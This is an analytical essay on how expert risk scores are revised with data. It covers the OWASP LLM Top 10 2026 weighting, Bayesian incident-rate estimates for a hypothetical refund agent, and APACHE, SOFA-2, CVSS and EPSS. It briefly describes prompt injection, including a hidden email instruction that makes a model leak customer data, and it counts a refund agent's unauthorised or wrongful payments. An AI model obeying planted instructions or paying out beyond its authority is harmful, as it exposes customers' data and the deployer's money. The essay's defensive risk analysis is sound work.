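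For this edition, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, according to ReversingLabs. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for software classifiers to sort them by type of risk. The vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to matter.

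| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Deceptive input changes what the model does | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches the wrong people | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or other component is compromised | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the data that shape the model | 4 | 5 |
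| Unbounded consumption | Requests overload the service or run up huge bills | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on a credible wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract hidden instructions or tool descriptions | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the search that selects what the model reads | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

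The changes in rank don't isolate the effect of the incident data, because practitioners also voted again and OWASP redefined several entries. For example, hidden context exposure replaced a narrower entry about leaked system prompts. Improper output handling fell five places even though its scope grew. Advait Patel, who created another OWASP tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

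Voters' rankings broadly matched the incident record on two of the top three risks. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports full agreement on sensitive information disclosure. According to Respan, excessive agency rose three places because both the votes and the incidents supported a higher rank. They differed most on misinformation, which voters ranked near the bottom of the list but which was near the top in the incident record. It rose only two places, which Invicti thinks is probably too little.

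### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This defence effect, as OWASP calls it, is another example of the treatment paradox.

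The explanation is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it. Many incidents would have supported the top ranking, and OWASP reads few incidents as a sign of good defences, so no count could have weakened the case for the ranking. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are getting better at detecting them. That fits poorly with a low count, unless protections outside the model are stopping most attacks.

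Prompt injection may instead look rare because of how incidents are labelled. It is an attack method, while most of the other entries describe a weakness or a result. If someone hides an instruction in an email and the model leaks customer data, a classifier that has to pick one label could reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure. Prompt injection would then have a low count even if it had caused a large share of the leaks. OWASP could test this by having people reread a few hundred of the leak records and note how each attack began. It could test the defence effect by comparing incident rates at companies with strong and weak protections.

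The ranking is also puzzling. If OWASP had averaged positions, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure, if it was second on both lists, would have scored 2 and ranked first. So OWASP either used something finer than positions, such as shares of the vote, or made an allowance for the defence effect. With shares, prompt injection could stay first only if its lead in the vote was more than a third of its deficit in incidents. Invicti calls the defence effect the main reason prompt injection stayed first, which suggests an allowance, but ReversingLabs reports that the weighting determines every position.

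### Is a quarter the right weight?

If the incidents were a fair sample, the credibility formula would give them far more than 25% of the weight. A 25% weight means n/(n + k) = 1/4, so k = 3n. With 6,639 incidents, the votes of a few hundred practitioners would be worth about 20,000 incidents. If OWASP had twice as many incidents next year, the formula with the same k would raise their weight to 40%. Keeping the weight at 25% would imply that the votes had become worth about 40,000 incidents.

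According to ReversingLabs, the authors defend the list as a consensus product and say that one noisy year of data could wrongly override practitioners' judgement. They consider a quarter enough to move an entry when opinion and evidence differ widely, but too little for imperfect data to rewrite the list.

With this much data, bias is a much better reason than noise for not relying on the incident data alone. If a risk accounts for 5% of the classified incidents, chance alone would rarely move that share outside 4.5% to 5.5%. But vulnerability databases collect flaws in published software and may never receive reports of a company's private mistakes, and adding more records of the same kind won't correct that bias.

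The formula can take bias into account. Suppose the vote's error has variance V, and the incident record has an independent error with variance B that does not shrink as incidents accumulate. The best weight for the record is then V/(V + B), however many incidents there are. This weight is 25% when B is three times V, that is, when the record's typical error is about 1.7 times the vote's. A fixed weight of 25% is therefore reasonable for anyone who believes the errors have that ratio, but neither error's size is known.

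The vote and the incidents also measure different things. Patel says the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the data record what has caused harm. Voters can reasonably rank a rare catastrophe above a common nuisance, but a ranking by incident count would put the nuisance first. The count also isn't adjusted for how many applications are exposed to each risk. Misinformation can occur in every application that produces answers, but weaknesses in vector search can occur only in applications that use it, so a low count may just mean that fewer applications use vector search. According to Respan, OWASP's better-known Top 10 for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. That makes it possible to calculate how common a weakness is.

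For these reasons, the separate rankings are probably more useful than the combined one. The paper seems to partly support this view, since it says of the vote and the data that "those disagreements taught us more than the agreements did". Developers can use the vote to decide which defences to keep and the incidents to see what still goes wrong despite existing defences.

The retailer should not copy the fixed weight, because it has one definition of an incident, a count of conversations, and experts who estimated the rate it now measures. If it always gave the recorded rate a weight of 25%, its estimate would be 0.25 × 1/20,000 + 0.75 × 1/5,000, or about 1 in 6,150, and would not change after ten million more conversations at the same recorded rate.

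### Setting the rules for revision in advance

Anyone who chooses the weight after seeing the incidents can get any answer between the prior and the record. For the refund agent, that range is 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20,000. The retailer should therefore write down the prior before launch, along with how it will estimate the detection rate, when it will update the estimate, and what result will change the agent's permissions.

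Suppose the agent's spending limit can rise once there is a 90% probability that its incident rate is below 1 in 10,000. After three incidents in 60,000 runs, the weak prior gives 89%. A manager who wants the higher limit could raise this to about 93% by cutting the prior's weight to a tenth. But with the prior unchanged, about 1,800 more runs without an incident would be enough to reach 90%, less than two days' work for the agent. If a fourth incident occurs first, the agent will need about 15,000 runs beyond the first 60,000, without a fifth incident.

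The retailer should update on a schedule, for example every 20,000 runs, and also immediately after any loss above a set amount. With a fixed prior, the timing of updates doesn't change the posterior, so a scheduled update can safely follow an emergency one. The main reason for a schedule is to stop managers from ordering a review only when they expect a convenient result. The retailer can change a rule that turns out to be wrong, but it should publish the estimate under both the old and new rules.

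### Discounting old data

The formulas so far give a run from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. That is hard to defend for AI. Jeremy London of the security company Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most LLM applications in 2024 were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools, but that agents with memory and tools had become the norm by 2026. Incidents from the older systems are therefore weak evidence of how often the newer ones fail.

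An analyst can discount old data by multiplying both the incidents and the runs by the same fraction. Suppose the retailer replaces the model inside its agent and decides to give the old record 20% of its original weight. Three incidents in 60,000 runs become 0.6 in 12,000. Adding the specialists' one incident in 5,000 runs gives a starting estimate for the new version of 1.6 in 17,000, or about 1 in 10,600.

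The retailer could instead discount the whole posterior, including the part that came from the specialists. Four incidents in 65,000 runs become 0.8 in 13,000, and the mean stays at 1 in 16,250. This makes sense if the retailer still considers the old estimate its best guess but is less sure of it. Discounting only the record makes sense if the specialists' reasons apply equally to the new version.

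If the new version then has two incidents in its first 10,000 runs, the discount matters a lot:

| Treatment of the old version's data | Estimate for the new version |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 1 in 12,500 |
| Whole posterior at 20% | 1 in 8,200 |
| Record at 20%, specialists at full weight | 1 in 7,500 |
| New version's runs only | 1 in 5,000 |

After several changes of model, the retailer can choose the discount that would have best predicted incidents in each new version's first months. Until then, the 20% discount is an expert judgement, and the retailer should set it before the new version has any incidents.

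Conditions can also change gradually, as customers learn new tricks. The retailer could then multiply all old data by 0.9 every month. At 30,000 runs a month, the discounted total can never exceed 300,000 runs, because 30,000/(1 − 0.9) = 300,000. Even with no incidents, the rule of three would give an upper bound no lower than about 1 in 100,000, however many years the agent had been running.

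## Replacing expert weights once outcomes are plentiful

Three incidents can correct the overall level of a scale, but testing the weights of its questions requires outcomes from many agents. Suppose an insurer collects records of 10,000 audited conversations for each of 1,000 refund agents. Before launch, the experts' form had sorted the agents into four groups and given each group a probability of at least one unauthorised payment.

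| Group | Agents | Experts' probability | Expected to have an incident | Had an incident | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 5% | 20 | 31 | 7.8% |
| Medium | 300 | 20% | 60 | 47 | 15.7% |
| High | 200 | 50% | 100 | 54 | 27.0% |
| Very high | 100 | 80% | 80 | 42 | 42.0% |

In this calibration table, the experts expected 260 agents to have an incident, and 174 did. Their probabilities were also too extreme, overestimating the risk in the top three groups and underestimating it in the lowest. If their estimate for the lowest group had been right, there would be 31 or more incidents in that group only about 1% of the time.

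The groups are still in the right order, so the form has some discrimination. If the insurer refused to cover the top two groups, it would turn away 96 of the 174 agents that had an incident (55%) and 204 of the 826 that didn't (25%). A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two shares against each other for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen agent with an incident had a higher score than a randomly chosen agent without one, counting ties as half. The area for this table is 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

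### The order of repair

The insurer should start with the repair that needs the fewest new numbers, because every extra number takes more incidents to estimate.

To **shift the level**, the insurer multiplies every agent's odds (the probability of an incident divided by the probability of none) by a single number, 0.49, which lowers the expected total to 174.

**Rescaling** takes two numbers, one for the level and one for the spread. Here the insurer takes the square root of each agent's original odds and multiplies it by 0.37. For the top group, odds of 4 become 2 and then 0.74, which is a probability of 42%.

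| Group | Experts | After the shift | After rescaling | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 2.5% | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Medium | 20% | 10.9% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| High | 50% | 32.7% | 26.9% | 27.0% |
| Very high | 80% | 66.1% | 42.4% | 42.0% |

The shift alone made the low group's estimate worse, because the experts had underestimated risk only for that group. An insurer that checked only the total would have missed this. Neither repair changes the order of the agents, so the area stays at 0.70.

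Refitting the weights can correct a large error in one weight yet improve the ranking only slightly. Suppose half of the medium group got its points for public access and the other half for reading uploaded documents. The experts gave both features the same weight, but 39 of the 150 agents with public access had an incident, compared with 8 of the 150 that read documents. If the insurer ranks the document readers last, the area under the ROC curve rises to 0.72. With 174 incidents, chance typically moves the measured area by about 0.02.

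The insurer can drop questions that don't predict incidents and add ones the experts overlooked, such as whether the agent can reopen a closed case.

A common rule of thumb is to have at least ten incidents per fitted weight, which means 40 for the retailer's four questions and 100 for the ten factors in AIVSS. The insurer should test the new weights on agents it didn't use to fit them, since fitted weights can predict new cases less accurately than equal weights, as they did in Dawes's example.

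### APACHE

Medical researchers have made these repairs to scores that began as expert opinion. In 1981, William Knaus and colleagues introduced APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), which measures how ill patients in intensive care are. A panel of doctors chose the measurements and gave each one 0 to 4 points, depending on how far it was from normal. The developers tested the score on 805 admissions to two hospitals and found that patients with higher scores tended to need more treatment later and were more likely to die.

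The original APACHE score had 34 measurements, which Medical Algorithms' *APACHE score* sorts by organ system. Seven concerned the heart and circulation and six the digestive system. Only one concerned the brain, so a deep coma could add at most 4 points out of a possible 136. This 3% share resulted from giving the brain a single measurement, and the panel probably never decided on it directly.

Knaus and colleagues revised the score four years later. *APACHE II* (1985) combines 12 measurements with the patient's age and previous health, and they tested it on 5,815 admissions to 13 hospitals. Most measurements still score up to 4 points, but reduced consciousness now scores up to 12, and the main kidney measurement scores up to 8 if the kidney failure is sudden. The maximum total is 71, so the share available for reduced consciousness rose from 3% to 17%.

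The revision also added coefficients for specific diseases, according to teaching slides from the University of Pittsburgh, so the same score can correspond to different risks. For example, a patient in a coma from a drug overdose may recover fully, while one with the same score after a cardiac arrest often won't.

The third version relied much more on data. *The APACHE III prognostic system* (1991) used 17,440 admissions to 40 American hospitals, 26 of them chosen at random. The developers fitted the weights statistically and included where the patient had been treated before intensive care. The area under the ROC curve was 0.90, compared with about 0.86 for APACHE II in its original data. The two figures come from different patients, so better weights may not explain all of the difference.

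Many hospitals stayed with APACHE II, which a doctor can add up on paper. The MSD Manual's *Critical Care Scoring Systems* still lists it among the most common systems and describes versions III (1991) and IV (2006) as more cumbersome and somewhat less used. For many purposes, a gain of a few hundredths in the area under the ROC curve may not be worth collecting extra measurements for every patient.

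Old weights can also become badly calibrated while still ranking patients well. In one surgical intensive-care unit, APACHE II predicted that 22.9% of 613 patients would die, but only 15.7% did. The gap, about 96 deaths instead of 140, is too large to be due to chance. The unit may have given better care than the hospitals in the original data, or the score may have overstated the risk for its mix of patients. Recalibrating the score on the unit's own patients would remove the gap in either case, along with any evidence that its care was better. A retailer that recalibrates a score on its own agents would similarly lose any evidence that its controls are better than other companies'.

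### SOFA and SOFA-2

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) went much longer without a revision. According to *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, European specialists developed it at a consensus meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published the final version in 1996. The score gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: brain, lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys and blood clotting. Every system has equal weight, and the total runs from 0 to 24.

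Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*, report how SOFA's successor was developed using the judgement of 60 experts and a large patient dataset. In the first five stages, the experts agreed on definitions over two Delphi exercises, reviewed the literature and drafted a score with eight organ systems. In the sixth, analysts tested the draft on 2.1 million patients. The experts then voted on the results, and the analysts tested the score on another 1.2 million patients. The data came from 1,319 intensive-care units in nine countries between 2014 and 2023, and included 270,108 deaths.

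Most of the changes are to the boundaries between grades. The middle grade for circulation had depended on drugs that doctors now seldom choose first, so it contained only 0.9% of patients. SOFA-2 redefines the grades around current drugs and doses, and the middle one now contains 8.9%. The limits for the lungs, on a standard measure of oxygen in the blood, changed from 400, 300, 200 and 100 to 300, 225, 150 and 75. Limits that a statistical program derived from the data supported the ones the experts had proposed.

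The two proposed additions failed. A digestive score was not associated with death among 406,469 Austrian patients. For the immune system, very low and very high white cell counts were both associated with more deaths, but the experts decided that the measure didn't properly capture immune failure. Under the project's rules, sound clinical meaning took precedence over predictive power.

Ranzani and colleagues publish the number of patients and deaths at every score for three of the datasets used in the final test. Grouped into bands, they look like this:

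| Points | Patients, original SOFA | Died | Patients, SOFA-2 | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 155,104 | 2.5% | 186,937 | 2.4% |
| 4–7 | 117,743 | 7.5% | 101,031 | 9.5% |
| 8–11 | 47,133 | 19.3% | 37,643 | 23.4% |
| 12–15 | 15,229 | 37.6% | 10,119 | 46.0% |
| 16–24 | 2,763 | 60.6% | 2,242 | 70.2% |

The experts who devised the original SOFA score in 1994 did not have this much data, yet deaths rise steeply from each band of their score to the next. The order is slightly wrong at the low end, where 2.4% of patients with one point died but only 2.0% of those with two points did. SOFA-2 corrects this. However, any given score above 3 indicates a higher risk of death in SOFA-2 than in the original, so a hospital that applied the old death rates to the new scores would underestimate the risk.

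Discrimination barely changed, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 for SOFA-2 and 0.77 for the original across five datasets. The counts behind the table give 0.80 and 0.78. *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2* reports that other groups later found the same. Ranzani and colleagues mainly wanted grades that describe organ failure under modern treatment, and didn't set out to improve prediction.

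They also argue that the way the new score reclassified patients shows that it describes them better. In one dataset, 13.5% of patients whose score went up died, compared with 8.6% of those whose score went down. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two groups may have had different original scores. A fairer test would compare patients who had the same original score.

SOFA-2 still weights all six organ systems equally, although data from 3.3 million patients would have been more than enough to fit separate weights. The project accepted some loss of predictive power, which may be small, to keep the score simple enough for a doctor to add up at the bedside.

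Missing data affected the level much more. Analysts gave missing measurements 0 points, and 9.5% of patients in the main analysis died, compared with 19.3% of those with complete records, probably because doctors order more tests for sicker people. The retailer's form could have the opposite bias. If a team leaves a question blank because nobody has checked the spending limit, scoring the blank as zero would treat the agent's least understood feature as safe.

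### How well CVSS predicts attacks

CVSS scores for software vulnerabilities were never meant to predict attacks, but many organisations use them that way. FIRST's description of its Exploit Prediction Scoring System, reposted by ThreatCluster, reports the measured results of fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more.

On 1 October 2023, the US database had version 3 scores for 139,473 flaws. Over the next 30 days, sensors recorded attempts to exploit 3,852 of them. The rule would have told organisations to fix 80,024 flaws, including 3,166 of those that attackers tried to exploit. FIRST describes such a rule with three figures:

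- Effort is the share of all flaws that the rule tells people to fix: 80,024/139,473 = 57.4%.
- Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the rule catches: 3,166/3,852 = 82.2%.
- Efficiency is the share of the fixes that go to exploited flaws: 3,166/80,024 = 4.0%.

CVSS scores contain some information about attacks. Attackers tried to exploit 4.0% of the flaws that scored 7.0 or more but only 1.2% of the others. Still, selecting flaws that scored 7.0 or more caught only about 1.4 times as many exploited flaws as selecting the same share of flaws (57.4%) at random. The rule's efficiency has also stayed low for years. Roytman and Jacobs (2019), in *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, put it at 5–7%, with coverage of 45–65%.

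### How EPSS learns from observed attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also from FIRST, estimates the probability that sensors will record an attempt to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. Its developers started in 2018 with a simple 16-variable statistical model that fitted in a spreadsheet, and began publishing daily scores in 2021.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version. Security companies and non-profit groups supplied records from intrusion detectors and from decoy systems that attract attackers. Over six and a half years, these sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws, or 6.4% of those published. For every flaw, the developers also collected 1,477 variables, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had released code to exploit it. A learning program then built a series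 of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, without anyone choosing the weights.

The developers trained EPSS on data up to October 2022 and tested it on attacks in December. They measured discrimination with the area under a curve of efficiency against coverage, which suits rare events better than the ROC curve. CVSS scored 0.051 and EPSS scored 0.779, while a random ranking would have scored about 0.04.

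The paper's evidence on calibration is more mixed. It cites a Brier score of 0.0162 as "objectively very low", but Brier scores tend to be low for rare events. Giving every flaw the same 4% chance would have scored about 0.04. The better evidence is a plot of predicted against observed frequencies, which nearly match.

EPSS version 5, the current version, came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports that version 5 scored 0.633 at ranking flaws by exploitation, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. The announcement gives no effort or coverage figures; the most recent are for version 4, in the company's *Introducing EPSS v4* from March 2025.

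| Test | Rule | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | CVSS 7.0 or more | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| October 2023 | EPSS 10% or more | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |
| Version 4, March 2025 | CVSS 7.0 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | About 6% |
| Version 4, March 2025 | EPSS, matched for coverage | 6% | About 75% | 47% |

In the version 4 comparison, an organisation could fix about 14,000 flaws instead of 121,000 and still cover roughly three quarters of the exploited ones.

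The system's developers ran all these tests, using the kind of sensor data that trained it. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, instead used whether a flaw later entered the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities as the outcome. They reconstructed each flaw's scores as of 30 days after its publication and selected the 5% of flaws that each system ranked highest.

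For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, the EPSS list included 16 of the 40 that entered the catalogue within the next 180 days, and the CVSS list included five. Fourteen were only on the EPSS list and three only on the CVSS list. If each of those 17 had been equally likely to be on either list, a split this favourable to EPSS would occur less than 1% of the time. For early 2026, the CVSS list included four of 11 and the EPSS list three, too few for a meaningful comparison. Both periods used version 4. In each period, more than half of the flaws that entered the catalogue were on neither list.

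The test also showed how coarse CVSS scores are. In the 2025 group, CVSS decided only 241 of the 1,919 places on the list. A tie-breaking rule based mainly on publication date filled the other 1,678 from 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8. Even the best possible choice among the tied flaws would have caught nine of the 40.

### Why CVSS remains in use

EPSS counts attempted attacks, even against systems that don't have the flaw, and it doesn't estimate the damage from a successful one. An organisation still needs a measure of severity, because a likely attack that slows a website may matter less than an unlikely one that exposes every customer record.

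A company can also use CVSS to score a flaw it has just found in its own software, before anyone else knows about it. EPSS lost that ability with version 2, when its developers moved from a spreadsheet to a central model that covers only published flaws.

Anyone can check a CVSS score by reading eight answers and doing some arithmetic. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that FIRST publishes the general method and results of EPSS but doesn't share the data, model or code behind it. This is partly because companies contribute private data on condition that only the scores become public. A merchant that fails a security scan can dispute the attack complexity in its CVSS score, but it would have little basis for disputing an 11% probability from a model it can't inspect.

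A probability can also change when the data change. Version 4 of EPSS added attacks seen in malware, which changed the number of flaws above a given threshold. Empirical Security's *EPSS* explains that this shift was unintentional and happened because the probabilities depend on which attacks the model learns from. A company that had promised to fix every flaw above a fixed percentage would have seen its workload change overnight.

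Existing rules favour CVSS as well. The card industry's CVSS threshold of 4.0 is part of how merchants prove compliance, and replacing it would mean agreeing on a new threshold, retraining scanning companies and explaining why some merchants that used to pass now fail. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching more precision* notes that CVSS has been the default for over a decade and recommends using EPSS alongside it. That seems right, as long as people don't multiply the two scores. CVSS is ordinal, so multiplying it by the EPSS probability wouldn't give an expected loss.

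### What each replacement took

| Revision | Years after the expert version | Data | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| APACHE II | 4 | 5,815 admissions | Similar use with about a third of the measurements |
| APACHE III | 10 | 17,440 admissions | ROC area from about 0.86 to 0.90 |
| SOFA-2 | 29 | 3.3 million patients, 270,108 deaths | ROC area from 0.77 to 0.79 |
| EPSS version 3, compared with CVSS | 18 | 12,243 exploited flaws | Efficiency–coverage area from 0.05 to 0.78 |

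More data didn't bring a bigger improvement. The medical panels judged how ill a patient was, which is close to the outcome later checked. CVSS experts judged how bad an attack would be, which is a poor guide to whether anyone will attempt it. The large gain from EPSS therefore comes mostly from predicting whether an attack will happen and adding new kinds of evidence, and much less from correcting the experts' weights.

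Large hospital networks had also recorded enough deaths to reweight SOFA long before SOFA-2 appeared, 29 years after the original. SOFA's six systems have 24 boundaries between grades, so the rule of thumb of ten deaths per boundary gives 240 deaths, or about 3,000 patients at SOFA-2's death rate of 8.1%. Measuring a gain of 0.02 reliably takes several times as many, which these networks had too. The revision took so long because experts from many countries had to agree on definitions, and registries had to agree to analyse their data in the same way. Hospitals also had a reason to wait, because changing the score makes new patients harder to compare with those in three decades of studies.

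The experts' choice of questions held up better than the numbers they assigned. APACHE II kept a subset of the original measurements, SOFA-2 kept all six organ systems, and EPSS uses the answers on the CVSS form as 15 of its variables. Analysts mainly changed the thresholds, the overall level and a few weights that were far too low, such as the one for coma. The insurer in the example should store the experts' ratings for each question as well as the total, because with only the total it could recalibrate the score but not refit the weights.

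### Which of these conditions AI agents share

AI agents share some of the conditions that made these revisions possible. Companies can log every conversation, so exposure is easier to count than it is for software flaws, where nobody knows how many vulnerable systems attackers could reach. Many companies also run copies of the same agent, so if they pooled their records, useful data could build up quickly. Existing forms, including AIVSS, already contain questions that analysts could test against outcomes.

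Incidents are much rarer than deaths in intensive care, though. At one unauthorised payment per 20,000 conversations, the retailer needs 2 million conversations to collect 100 incidents, which takes about five and a half years at 1,000 conversations a day. If it replaces the model every six months, each version will have about nine incidents, enough to roughly correct the level but not to estimate ten new weights.

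To refit the weights, analysts need incident data from agents that differ in features such as spending limits and tools but are otherwise similar. Eleven retailers using the same agent could collect 100 incidents in six months, but if they all had the same spending limit and tools, their data couldn't show how much a spending limit reduces risk. Analysts also have to know which controls each agent had, because effective controls can make a risky agent look safe (the treatment paradox).

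Agents also change faster than patients. Ranzani and colleagues could pool ten years of records because kidney failure in 2014 was much like kidney failure in 2023. EPSS has to keep up with attackers who change their methods, but according to Empirical Security, version 3 lost only a little accuracy in two years. Nobody has shown that weights fitted to one generation of agents still work for the next.

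The outcome itself is less certain when it is an unauthorised payment rather than a death. Every hospital notices when a patient dies, and the registries behind SOFA-2 all recorded deaths in intensive care, but unauthorised payments can go unnoticed, and companies may count them differently. AI companies also have no equivalent registries with a common definition, complete counts and records of the cases where nothing went wrong.

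The retailer could follow EPSS and predict attempts instead of losses. Its agent proposed 40 wrongful refunds in 100,000 conversations, so the retailer would collect 100 such proposals in about eight months, an eighth of the time needed to collect 100 unauthorised payments. Even then, a model might be retired before the count was complete, so several retailers would have to pool their records. The refitted score would rank agents by how often they attempt wrongful payments. It would have the same gap as EPSS, because it wouldn't estimate how often the spending limit fails or how much money the retailer would lose.
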